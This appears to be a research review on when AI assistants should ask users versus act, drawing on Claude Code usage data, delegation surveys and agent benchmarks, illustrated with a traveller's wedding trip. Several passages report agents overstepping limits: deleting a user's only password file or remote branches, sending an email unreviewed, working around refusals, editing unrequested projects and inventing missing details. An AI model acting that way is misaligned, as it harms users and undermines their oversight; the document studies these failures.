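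The 70% figure measures who made the decisions, which may not be who wanted to make them. A programmer has to tell Claude what to build, even if she would rather have left that choice to someone else. She may also leave the choice of files and commands to Claude because she never notices it. The percentages count a trivial decision the same as an important one. They also leave out sessions in which Claude ran without a person taking part, a substantial share of use, so they may miss the people who delegate most completely.

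### From approving to interrupting

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can choose to approve all actions automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the rate had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

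People can grant Claude more freedom and also interrupt it more, because a user who approves every action can stop Claude by refusing permission, while one who has turned on auto-approval has to interrupt. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving individual actions to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. On the levels of control described earlier, they move from having the assistant propose and wait to having it act and report.

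Growing trust is only one possible reason for this change. New users may take a while to find the auto-approval setting, and experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction. The figures may also reflect who keeps using the product. They cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. People who disliked working with Claude had probably left long before then.

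Users may interrupt Claude for reasons other than wanting to take back a decision. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Only 7% of interruptions were from people who wanted to take the next step themselves, and 5% from people who wanted to change the requirements. Claude also often stopped to return a decision to the user, offering a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and asking for approval before acting in 11%.

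People have also let Claude work for longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was steady across model releases, so Anthropic suggests growing trust and more ambitious tasks played a part. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic infers that models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

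### Why other decisions may differ

The figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and benefits if customers believe that its models deserve more freedom. It relied on Claude to classify the sessions, and privacy rules prevented its researchers from reading the conversations. They did check the classifications against other records, such as whether any lines of code had changed. Anthropic lists many of these weaknesses itself.

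Programming is also unusually easy to supervise. Programmers can run the code, test it and compare versions before releasing anything. Anthropic warns that people may give up step-by-step approval more slowly in law, medicine or finance, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it. Its records of Claude's use in other companies' software include other kinds of work, but nearly half of the actions were software engineering. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

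A test can show that code works, whichever method Claude chose, so a programmer loses little by ignoring most execution decisions. There is no such test for personal decisions, such as choosing a wedding gift or writing a message to the family.

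## What signs show whether a person wants to make a decision?

An assistant can look for signs that the traveller would rather choose the wedding gift herself. Before asking her anything, it can consider what she typed, what each possible action would do and whom it would affect. It may also have a record of how she handled similar choices.

Lubars and Tan made an early attempt to find out which features of a task go with a wish to delegate it to AI. They proposed four factors and split each into parts that people could rate:

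- Motivation covers how much a person enjoys the task, wants to master it and values the result.
- Difficulty covers the effort, expertise, creativity and social skill the task takes, and confidence that a human can do it.
- Risk covers how unpredictable the task is, how much harm a failure would do and whether someone would have to answer for it.
- Trust covers the AI's ability, whether it would protect the person's interests and whether it would have to explain itself.

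Researchers collected 100 tasks from research papers, news coverage and everyday life. About 1,000 Americans on the crowdworking website Mechanical Turk then rated one random task each. Half imagined doing the task themselves. The other half imagined asking someone else, such as a doctor, to do it, and did not rate motivation.

The more respondents in Lubars and Tan's survey trusted the AI's ability, the more of the task they wanted it to do. This was the strongest correlation, at 0.52 for tasks they would do themselves and 0.59 for tasks they would give to someone else. Trust that the AI would protect their interests came second (0.48 and 0.52). Respondents wanted less AI in tasks that needed social skills (about −0.30 in both groups) or creativity (−0.22 and −0.29). Motivation and risk had no significant correlation after Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of tests. In later surveys,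 Wheeler and colleagues also found that trust mattered most, but Shao and colleagues, with a larger sample, found that motivation mattered too, since workers wanted less automation of tasks they enjoyed.

Trust is a hard sign for an assistant to use. The assistant can't observe the traveller's trust directly, and she may want to choose the gift herself even if she trusts the assistant, because she thinks a sister should choose it.

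The type of task is also a weak sign, because people disagreed about the same task. Lubars and Tan measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.06 for tasks people would do themselves and 0.17 for tasks they would give to someone else. Some of this disagreement may come from careless answers, but it suggests that an assistant can't tell whether a person wants to choose a wedding gift themselves just by checking a list of tasks that people like to keep.

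### Whether the action can be undone

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, for five tasks. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

| Task | Stakes | Trust | Wish to be asked first |
|---|---|---|---|
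| Find a tuition deadline in a folder of documents | Low | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Find the right version of an assignment to submit | High | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email reached another person, and the student couldn't take it back. All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent it without asking, though most thought the email was adequate or good. One had told the agent to send it and still believed it should have stopped for a review, in case there was something to add or leave out.

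Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reversibility. The agent sent the email itself, but for the assignment it only identified a file, which the student could check before submitting anything. The contrast between the two tasks may therefore reflect whether the agent acted or only advised. The students also worked with a test email account and invented documents, so they had less to lose than they would in real life.

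Programmers who use agents at work report similar concerns. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 about agents' permission requests. The practitioners weighed how much an action could affect, how risky it was and whether they could undo it. Nearly all survey respondents (98.1%) were more willing to let an agent read files than to grant other permissions, and 81.3% were more willing when the access had clear limits. Most (69.2%) were less willing to let an agent delete files, and 23.4% said they would never allow it. One interviewee relied on backups and version control to recover from mistaken deletions.

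Whether a decision can be reversed mainly shows how bad a wrong guess would be. On the trip, the assistant has more reason to pause before booking a non-refundable room than one with free cancellation. But the traveller may have been looking forward to picking the hotel herself, even if she could easily cancel the assistant's choice.

### What is at stake

High stakes are a weak sign that someone wants to make a decision, but a better sign that they want to see it before it takes effect. After the experiment with OpenClaw, the students strongly agreed that they preferred to approve important actions (4.60 out of 5). Yet they least wanted to be asked about the assignment, which had the highest stakes, presumably because they still controlled the submission. Among the practitioners, 70.1% said they watched an agent more closely when the work was important or risky, but someone can watch closely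 and still leave the choices to the agent.

The stakes seem to have a stronger effect in the medical tasks in Lubars and Tan's survey. On a scale from 1 (no AI) to 4 (AI only), respondents gave an average of 2.4 for diagnosing flu, 2.2 for depression and 2.0 for cancer. But they also trusted the AI less for more serious illnesses, so the stakes may not explain the difference. Either way, a patient who doesn't want an AI to diagnose her usually wants a doctor to do it, rather than to do it herself.

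Price doesn't seem to be a reliable sign of whether a person wants to make a decision. The traveller probably wants to choose the gift herself and let the assistant pick the flight, even though the flight may cost ten times as much. She may well want to approve the payment for the flight, but the assistant can find a flight first and then ask her once.

### Who else is affected

The evidence is mixed on whether people want to make decisions themselves when those decisions affect others. Wheeler and colleagues asked respondents how much each activity influenced the well-being of people they cared about, and the answers did not predict how much automation respondents wanted. Earlier research by Steffel, Williams and Perrmann-Graham found that people were more likely to hand off an unappealing choice when it was for someone else. But the students wanted much more control over an email to a professor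 than over their own schedule.

These results may be compatible if people care less about whether an action affects others than about whether it communicates something on their behalf. A traveller might be relieved if somebody else picked her parents' room, since they may complain about it. She would be less relieved if her assistant had told them, in her name, that they would have to share a bathroom. No study here tests this explanation directly, and the choice of room could also send a message if her parents take it as a sign of how much she values them.

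### Ends and means

In the Claude Code records, people made most of the planning decisions and few of the execution decisions, so a person is more likely to want to decide what to do, such as whether to attend the rehearsal dinner, than how to do it.

An assistant can do good work and still take over something the person wanted to do herself. In one of the Reddit complaints analysed in *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), a user had wanted an agent to recommend changes to a document, but it started rewriting sections. Similarly, somebody who asks for comments on a wedding speech has kept the writing for herself and hasn't asked for a new speech, even a much better one.

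People can also care about how a task is done for reasons unrelated to the result. In the practitioner survey, 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 58.9% would never give it access to email or other personal information. When someone refuses a particular method, the assistant has to work out what else the refusal covers. One interviewee rejected several requests from the coding agent Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method respected the earlier refusals.

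Salerno and colleagues therefore distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. Suppose the traveller won't let her assistant search her email for the venue's address. If she just wants to keep her email private, the assistant can look at the wedding website instead. If she doesn't want the assistant involved in family matters, messaging her cousin for the address would be no better than reading the email.

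### Enjoyment and dread

Two tasks from Lubars and Tan's survey show how enjoyment might matter. Respondents found reading bedtime stories to their child far more motivating than scheduling an important business meeting (4.8 against 2.6 out of 5). They trusted AI about equally with the two tasks (3.2 and 3.6) and saw less risk in reading the stories. But they wanted less AI involvement in the stories than in the meeting (an average of 1.8 against 3.0 on the four-point scale). Only about five people rated each task, so the comparison illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for it.

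Enjoyment is also hard to recognise from behaviour. If the traveller has looked at gifts every evening for a week, she may be having fun or stuck. Given the same browsing history, one assistant could leave her alone and another could choose for her. A comment such as "I can't wait to pick something out" is much better evidence of enjoyment than the hours she spent looking.

Dread is no easier to interpret. People often delegate choices they expect to regret, but they may also want to make a painful choice themselves. The traveller might dread telling her sister that she can't be a bridesmaid, yet be horrified if an assistant did it for her. If she dreads comparing baggage fees, though, she would probably be happy to let the assistant do it.

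### Expertise

An assistant can often tell from a conversation how much someone knows. Anthropic rated the expertise of Claude Code's users by how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct them. The ratings were specific to the task, so a senior engineer asking her first question about an unfamiliar programming language counted as a beginner. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if she knew exactly which accounting rules the program had to enforce.

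Expertise isn't generally a sign that a person wants to decide. Lubars and Tan found no significant link between people's confidence in their own ability and how much they would delegate. Respondents who imagined giving the task to someone else wanted slightly less AI involvement when they had more confidence in that person (a correlation of −0.16). Knowing a subject can make delegating easier, as it seemed to for expert users of Claude Code.

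Expertise changes how the assistant should read a request. A frequent flyer who writes "aisle seat, hand luggage only, at least 90 minutes to change planes" has made the choices she cares about and can probably leave the rest to the assistant. Someone who has never flown and writes "get me a flight" may not know that these choices exist, so her silence about luggage is weak evidence that she doesn't mind.

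### What the person left open

No request covers every decision, so an assistant has to interpret what the person left out. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overeager Coding Agents* with two versions of harmless programming tasks, identical except that one stated what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code went beyond its permission in 17.1% of the matched cases without that statement and in none with it.

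In an example from Qu and colleagues, a user asked four agents to tidy a folder of five files. Two were obviously rubbish, and a cautious agent would delete those and ask about the rest. Another file had an old-looking name but contained the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents deleted it, treating the user's silence about that file as permission.

Product design also affected how often agents overstepped. Across the benchmark, an agent that asks before continuing overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5% of runs, depending on the underlying model, compared with 5.4 to 27.7% for three more permissive agents. Users of the permissive agents therefore have more need to spell out limits.

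Clear limits help only if the agent follows them. Among the failures that Mittal and colleagues found on Reddit, 13.0% involved an agent ignoring an explicit instruction, and 7.5% involved an agent working outside the task, so vague requests don't explain all overreach. These figures don't measure how often either failure happens overall, because people choose what to complain about.

If a traveller writes "book a hotel near the venue, under $200", she has settled the location and price but left open the type of bed, the cancellation terms and whether to stay at her cousins' hotel. She may not care about the bed, may assume that anyone would choose free cancellation, and may not know where her cousins are staying. The request alone doesn't show which of these reasons explains each omission.

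### How assistants misread wording

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives several examples of words that authorise less than an agent might think, some adapted from the company's own incident log. In these examples, a branch is a separate line of work on a program, which may be on the programmer's own computer (local) or a server (remote). A PR, or pull request, is a set of changes that a programmer proposes to add to a project. The table's last column applies the same mistakes to the wedding.

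| What the person said or did | A reading that goes too far | The same mistake on the trip |
|---|---|---|
| "Clean up old branches" | Delete remote branches, when the user may have meant only local ones | "Clear out my old bookings": the assistant cancels rooms she is holding for relatives |
| "Cancel my job" | Delete the running job with the most similar name, which may belong to someone else | "Cancel my hotel": it cancels her cousin's reservation |
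| "Can we fix this?" | Start fixing it | "Can we get there earlier?": it changes the flight |
| "Clean up the PR" | Overwrite the project's history | "Tidy up my message to the family": it sends the message |
| Approved a similar action once | Take a larger action without approval | She approved a $30 train ticket: it buys a $600 flight |

In the first example, the agent listed the remote branches, picked those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. It understood that the goal was to have fewer old branches, but the request didn't specify whose branches or which copies to delete. The request was vague and the deletion permanent, so a wrong guess could do serious harm.

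"Can we fix this?" is harder to interpret. Anthropic treats it as a question rather than an order, which is the safer reading when a fix could damage something. But in conversation, people often phrase orders as questions. A traveller who asks "Can you find me an earlier flight?" will be annoyed if the assistant only answers "Yes". The assistant can search at once, because searching doesn't commit her to anything, and leave her existing ticket alone until she says she wants to change it.

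Assistants can also interpret instructions too narrowly. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tested agents that had to cancel a subscription while the company offered discounts or a pause. The models did not take the instruction to cancel as refusing these offers unless the user had ruled them out in advance. Most people who say "cancel it" have already decided to leave, so an agent that accepts a pause reopens that decision. The models that failed most visibly were small, and stronger assistants may do better.

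### Permission and intention

An agent can stay within its permissions and still do something the person never asked for. One practitioner in the study by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to an entire workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another found that an agent with full permission created extra files and edited the project's introductory document. Salerno and colleagues conclude that permission systems should distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user wanted. In their survey, 67.3% of respondents were less willing to grant a request that didn't fit the task, and 63.6% checked unexpected requests more carefully.

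The traveller may have given her assistant a credit card so that it could book flights. The assistant could also use the card to buy a gift, but her permission to use it is little evidence that she wants the assistant to choose one. Refusing a permission also doesn't necessarily mean that someone wants to make the decision themselves. Many of the practitioners' refusals concerned passwords, personal data and control of the computer, so they are better evidence of security concerns than of which decisions the practitioners enjoy making.

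Past approvals are limited evidence of whether a person wants to make a decision. Of the respondents, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% approved them by default. Others found the requests tiring or were working against a deadline. But 22.4% refused to give blanket permission because they preferred to be asked each time. The respondents were practitioners who volunteered and described their own habits, so the true share who approve without reading could well be higher.

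A traveller who approves ten bookings in a row may like the assistant's choices, or she may have stopped reading them. The speed of her approvals doesn't show which, because someone can approve a booking within a second out of either trust or fatigue. An occasional edit or refusal is better evidence that she is still paying attention.

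## When should an assistant ask instead of acting?

A request rarely makes clear whether the traveller wants to make a decision herself, so her assistant must either act on a guess or interrupt her with a question. The assistant can use decision theory to compare these options. For each one, it multiplies the value of every possible result by its probability and adds the products to get the option's expected utility. It then chooses the option with the higher expected utility.

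### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), applied this method to LookOut, a Microsoft program that helped people schedule meetings mentioned in their email. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to see her calendar or make an appointment. It had learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Based on this estimate, it did nothing, asked whether she wanted help, or opened the calendar and drafted an appointment for her to check.

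Horvitz assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each of four outcomes, because the program may act or not, and the user may want the action or not. If p is the probability that she wants it, then:

*expected utility of acting = p × (value of acting if she wants it) + (1 − p) × (value of acting if she doesn't)*

The expected utility of doing nothing has the same form but uses the values of not acting. Suppose opening the calendar is worth 1 if the user wants it and 0.6 if she doesn't, because she has to close it again. Doing nothing is worth 0.4 if she wants the calendar and 1 if she doesn't. If p is the probability that she wants it, acting is worth 0.6 + 0.4p on average, and doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.6p. The two are equal at p = 0.4, so LookOut should open the calendar whenever p is above 0.4.

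LookOut can also ask the user whether she wants the calendar. A needless question usually bothers her less than an unwanted calendar, but if she does want the calendar, she would rather get it without being asked. If asking is worth 0.9 whether or not she wants the calendar, LookOut should do nothing when p, the probability that she wants it, is below about 0.17, ask when p is between 0.17 and 0.75, and act when p is above 0.75.

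These thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted calendar does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so LookOut's threshold for opening one should be higher. If she is in a hurry, failing to help her does more harm, so the threshold for acting falls. Users could enter their own values for the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly.

### A simple rule for asking

LookOut had to infer whether the user wanted anything done. The traveller has already asked for a hotel, so her assistant only has to decide whether to book one or ask her first, which is a simpler calculation. The rule below is an illustration based on Horvitz's approach, not a published result.

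Let p now be the probability that the assistant picks the hotel the traveller would pick. The wrong hotel leaves her worse off by a loss L. A question has an interruption cost c, which covers her time, attention and annoyance. If the right hotel is worth W to her, then on average:

- Acting is worth W − (1 − p)L.
- Asking is worth W − c.

W appears in both, so it makes no difference to the comparison:

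*ask when (1 − p)L > c*

In other words, the assistant should ask when the expected loss from guessing is greater than the cost of the question.

The rule assumes that she always names the hotel that suits her best, but she might misjudge a neighbourhood she has never visited. Let e be the probability that she picks the wrong hotel, and p the probability that the assistant finds the best one for her. Asking then saves only (1 − p − e)L. If the assistant is more likely than she is to find the best hotel, this amount is negative, and asking her to choose would give her a worse hotel on average.

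She might still want to choose. Let v be what she gains from making the choice herself, apart from any effect on which hotel she gets. It is positive if she enjoys choosing and negative if she dreads it. Going back to the assumption that her answer is correct, asking is now worth W − c + v, and the rule becomes:

*ask when (1 − p)L + v > c*

In the lottery experiment by Freundt and colleagues, v was slightly positive on average, but negative for more than a quarter of participants.

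### Four decisions on the trip

Suppose each question causes the traveller $1.50 worth of trouble. The other numbers in the table are also invented. The last decision is which of two old friends to visit on her only free afternoon. She has told the assistant to sort it out because she hates the thought of choosing between them.

| Decision | p | L | v | (1 − p)L + v | Compared with c = $1.50 | Result |
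|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable hotel | 0.90 | $10 | $0 | $1 | Lower | Act |
| Non-refundable hotel | 0.90 | $200 | $0 | $20 | Higher | Ask |
| Wedding gift | 0.95 | $20 | $3 | $4 | Higher | Ask |
| Which friend to visit | 0.90 | $30 | −$2 | $1 | Lower | Act |

The assistant is equally sure about both hotels, but a mistake costs twenty times as much when the booking is non-refundable. It would need to be over 99% sure to book the non-refundable room without asking, compared with 85% for the refundable one.

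The assistant should ask about the gift because the traveller wants to choose it herself. Without v, the value she places on choosing, the expected loss from buying its best guess would be only $1, and the assistant would be right to buy the gift without asking. But v alone is greater than the cost of the question, so the assistant should ask even if it were certain to pick the same gift she would.

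For the visit, v has the opposite effect. The expected loss from guessing is $3, which would normally justify asking, but making her choose would cost her another $2. The result is close, because the assistant should ask if its guess is less than about 88% likely to be right.

### A good guess is not permission

The rule applies only to actions that the assistant has permission to take. In *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of assistants that take the initiative, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) treat permission as a fixed limit, not as something to weigh against benefits. Otherwise, a large enough benefit could justify an unauthorised purchase. In their model, the assistant keeps a record of what the user has authorised, for what purpose and until when, and only verified consent or its withdrawal changes the record. If permission is unclear, the assistant may ask for it but may not act.

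Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, studied how far people would let an agent go once it had found a suitable product or hotel. Fifteen people imagined themselves as shoppers described in written profiles and decided whether the agent should buy automatically, confirm first or not buy. In the most favourable case, the item suited the shopper, the description answered her usual concern, the price was normal, and she could return the item. Even then, participants allowed an automatic purchase in only 26 of 63 judgments, while they required confirmation in 33 and ruled out buying in four.

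The probability of a good choice was high here and the loss from a bad one was low, so the rule without v would probably favour buying. The people who wanted to confirm may have valued making the choice themselves, but they may also have distrusted the agent or wanted to watch their spending. The experiment can't tell these reasons apart. The participants were also playing a role, and two of them had co-written the paper, though they gave their judgments before seeing any results.

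Shimizu and colleagues also gave the same cases to sixteen AI models, with standing instructions that ranged from very cautious to very permissive. The models held back from buying non-refundable hotel rooms in 81% of cases when the user had told them to buy only if certain, but in 10% when she had told them to buy the best match. A user who gives the second instruction has arguably accepted some risk, but she may not have been thinking about cancellation terms.

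### Calculating what a question is worth

The simple rule assumes that one question settles everything, but most questions reveal only part of what a person wants. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a more general method from decision theory, which has a language model estimate how much each possible question would improve its decision:

1. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability.
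2. It works out the best action under these probabilities and the expected utility of that action.
3. For each question it might ask, it predicts the possible answers and how likely each one is.
4. It updates its probabilities for each answer, finds the best action again, and averages the results.
5. The increase in expected utility is the value of information. The model asks the question with the highest value after subtracting the cost of asking, or acts if no question is worth its cost.

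For example, suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that the traveller would prefer hotel A and a 40% chance that she would prefer hotel B, and the wrong one would cost her $50. If it books A now, the expected loss is $20. It could first ask whether she will have a car. Suppose she is equally likely to say yes or no, and a yes would raise the probability that she prefers A to 90%, while a no would lower it to 30%. The assistant would book A after a yes, with an expected loss of $5, and B after a no, with an expected loss of $15. The average loss would be $10 instead of $20, so the question is worth $10 before subtracting the inconvenience of asking. The assistant might learn more about her tastes by asking about pillows, but that question is worth nothing here if the assistant would book A whatever she answered.

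Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash use the method to guess an animal, diagnose a disease, recommend a flight and shop online. They compared it with simpler strategies, such as asking a fixed number of questions or continuing until the model's confidence passed a threshold. The method matched or beat the best of these in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the simpler strategies for each task. It also responded to the stakes. A correct diagnosis earned ten times the reward of a correct animal guess, and the model kept asking about the disease for several rounds after the confidence-threshold strategy had stopped.

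The method did worse when the penalty for asking was high. In one series of guessing games with Gemini, it scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while asking nothing scored 0. A model that estimated the value of its questions correctly should not, on average, score lower by asking than by not asking, so Gemini probably overestimated that value. Dong and colleagues also apply the same penalty to every question, although the tenth is probably more annoying than the first.

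### Noticing that a request is vague

An assistant may have low confidence because a task is hard or because the request is unclear. If a traveller wants a quiet hotel and the reviews disagree, the assistant should read more reviews, but if she hasn't said which nights she needs, it should ask her. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) therefore had models rate both their confidence in each action and how much the request left open before acting. If a model rated the second at 0.5 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1, it had to ask.

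Matsnev tested five models on shopping and simulated household tasks, and removed details from half the requests, so a household request might become "put a mug somewhere". The table compares the two-number method with a version in which models reported only their confidence but could still ask questions. Percentages are averages across the five models.

| Tasks | Measure | Confidence only | Two numbers |
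|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Vague requests that led to a question | 14% | 48% |
| Shopping | Questioned requests that really were vague | 26% | 45% |
| Household | Vague requests that led to a question | 34% | 70% |
| Household | Questioned requests that really were vague | 72% | 71% |

Reporting the second number made models much more likely to question a vague request. But in shopping, where half of all requests were vague, they were still no better than chance at choosing which ones to question. GPT-5.1 did especially badly, questioning only about one in ten vague requests. The extra instructions also seemed to distract the models a little, as the average success rate across all of Matsnev's benchmarks fell from 28.6% to 27.0%.

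Li, Wu and Meng (2026) also found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that instructions alone were not enough, because their models either questioned every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They therefore trained models with two rewards, one for asking only when a request was ambiguous and one for getting an answer that made the correct response more likely. *AgentAbstain* (2026), however, describes earlier research in which ten models all asked too few questions, especially later in a conversation, and agents made up missing details instead of asking for them.

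### When the assistant is too sure of itself

Every method so far depends on the assistant's estimate of its own chance of being right. In Matsnev's tests, GPT-5.1's confidence was consistently higher than its success rate, and the average gap ranged from 24 to 66 percentage points. The tests measured confidence about finishing a task, not about picking what the user would pick, but a model that is overconfident about one may well be overconfident about the other.

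Overconfidence matters most when the choice between asking and acting is close. Suppose the assistant believes its choice of refundable hotel is 90% likely to be right, but the true figure is 70%. The expected loss is then $3 instead of $1, so it should have asked. The same mistake makes no difference for the non-refundable hotel, where the assistant would ask anyway, or for the gift, where the traveller's wish to choose is enough to justify asking.

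Better estimates help only if the model acts on them. Shimizu and colleagues studied cases where product information on the point the shopper cared about was missing or contradictory. In 60% of the purchases models made anyway, they had reported this problem. The researchers then had a second, cheaper model check the information before each purchase and require confirmation if it was inadequate. In a replay of the models' decisions under the most permissive instruction, this check stopped all such purchases and required 181 confirmations, compared with 657 for confirming everything.

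### Asking about the facts that matter

A model may correctly decide to ask a question but fail to identify what to ask. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, test this with Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks such as scheduling drivers and assigning nurses. The agent gets a short request and incomplete records. An "operator", played by a person or another AI model, has several facts that the agent can get only by asking.

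In one task, the agent plans shared rides for two vehicles. The records allow the first vehicle to return at 11:40, but today it must be back by 10:00. The second must be back by 10:40, which sounds just as important but doesn't affect the best plan. Tang, Fan and colleagues call a fact like the second deadline a twin. An agent that understands what its plan depends on should uncover relevant facts much more often than it uncovers twins.

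Optimisation software measures how much a fact matters to an agent that doesn't know whether it is true. The software finds the plan whose worst case is least bad and calculates how far that plan can fall short of the best one, a shortfall the researchers call the regret. If the regret is zero, the same plan is best whether or not the fact is true, so the agent doesn't need to ask. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit but doesn't change the recipe, so it isn't worth asking about.

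The researchers tested four models with a simulated operator modelled on 79 sessions with human participants. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, produced an unworkable first plan in 58% of tasks, and the worst, GLM-5.3 Flash, did so in 98%. When the models were given all the facts at the start, these failure rates fell to between 5 and 28%, so missing information caused most of the failures.

GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions. The other three models uncovered 39 to 52% of the relevant facts and 32 to 41% of the twins, so they were only slightly better at finding relevant facts than twins. Asking more questions did not solve this. On 17 of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task but uncovered 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins.

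The benchmark is stricter than most conversations because operators answer only questions about specific things. Asking "Is there anything else I should know?" gets no information from them, though it might work well with the traveller. But people were less helpful than the simple rule assumes. After an incorrect plan, 43% of the human replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of those from a standard simulated operator. An assistant may therefore need to ask a second question where the rule counts only one.

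Programming assistants have a similar weakness. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) found that even advanced models asked poor questions about ambiguous requirements. Models that reason at length before answering can write better code from complete requirements but were not much better at asking about missing ones.

### Questions that give the choice back

Nearly all of these methods treat a question as a way to get information. In Ask2Decide, a fact is worth asking about only if it could change the best plan. The method of Dong and colleagues gives a question no value if every answer would lead to the same action. In Matsnev's tests, the agent receives the missing details and then finishes the task itself. Under these methods, an assistant that already knew which gift the traveller would pick would buy it without asking her.

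People also want to be asked for other reasons. Some of the people Wheeler and colleagues surveyed wanted to keep the final say. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) studied 30 people and found that trust fell sharply after an assistant misjudged just once how far it should go on its own, even when the result was correct. The loss L doesn't capture this, because it arises only when the assistant picks the wrong thing.

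Tang, Cao and colleagues come closest to including v, the value of making the choice. They prove that a question can't have positive information value if its answer changes nothing, but add that asking may still be polite or good for the relationship. Their formula can include such immediate effects, but they don't list v separately among the benefits and drawbacks, which include interruption, mistakes and privacy.

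This omission affects both when the assistant should ask and what it should ask. With the numbers in the table, asking the traveller what her sister likes is worth at most $1, less than the $1.50 it costs. Asking the traveller to pick one of three gifts is worth $4, because it lets her make the choice herself.

To choose between the two friends, the assistant would do better to ask a question that doesn't hand the choice back to the traveller. It could ask which friend she saw more recently and then decide for her. If her answer settled the matter, the question would cost $1.50 and save the full $3 expected loss, which would be better than either guessing or asking her to pick a friend.

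### Between asking and acting

An uncertain assistant can often avoid making a risky guess without immediately asking a question. According to *Vision* (2026), it might offer a suggestion, wait for more evidence or choose a reversible alternative. For example, it could adjust the lights at home automatically in situations where it has often seen what the user prefers, but only suggest the change in a new situation.

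Suppose the traveller's assistant finds the non-refundable room while she is on a long flight, and the hotel is nearly full. Asking her would normally cost $1.50, but waiting for her answer might now cost $30 on average because someone else could book the room. Booking the non-refundable room has an expected cost of $20. If a refundable rate is $12 more, booking it has an expected cost of $13, which is the extra $12 plus a 10% chance of losing $10. The assistant should book the refundable room and tell her when she lands. If she were available to answer, asking would be better.

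Acting first and reporting afterwards works only if the person reads the report in time. The loss from booking the wrong refundable hotel is $10 only if the traveller notices the mistake before free cancellation ends. If she misses half of the mistakes and loses $200 on each of those, the average loss from a wrong hotel is $105. Even with a 90% chance of being right, the expected loss is then $10.50, and the assistant should ask first. The software practitioners studied by Salerno and colleagues cared whether they could work out afterwards what an agent had done.

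Being able to undo an assistant's action doesn't help much if the person wants to make the choice themselves, but the assistant can still do part of the work. Horvitz recommends doing less, but doing it correctly, when the user's goal is uncertain. When LookOut couldn't tell which day an email referred to, it showed the whole week and let the user pick the time. The assistant could similarly find several gifts that would arrive before the wedding and let the traveller choose one.

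An assistant can also wait for a better moment to ask. LookOut gave users time to read a message before offering help, and waited longer after long messages. In the study by Oh and colleagues, participants often rejected help that competed with what they were doing, but accepted help when the assistant worked while they were inactive, even if they had to correct the result. If the traveller is at work, the assistant could prepare its list of gifts during the day and show it to her in the evening. She would still make the choice, and the question would interrupt her less.

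## Can an assistant learn where one person draws the line?

Whether to ask or act depends on facts that differ between people, such as how much the traveller enjoys choosing gifts and how much a question annoys her. An assistant that works for her for months could learn some of these facts from three sources. She might write a rule, such as "always ask before spending". She might approve some bookings and refuse others, which would show what she allows without her explaining it. She might also correct the assistant after a mistake, with an instruction such as "Don't message my family without showing me first."

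### Rules written in advance

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested written rules with 113 Americans who did not work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions as it sorted email, arranged to get them to the airport and finished travel plans. Eleven actions were part of the job, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the job, which Yan calls overreach.

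One group approved or refused each action. A second group had an AI reviewer, which let eight actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the job, to the person. The third group began by writing standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

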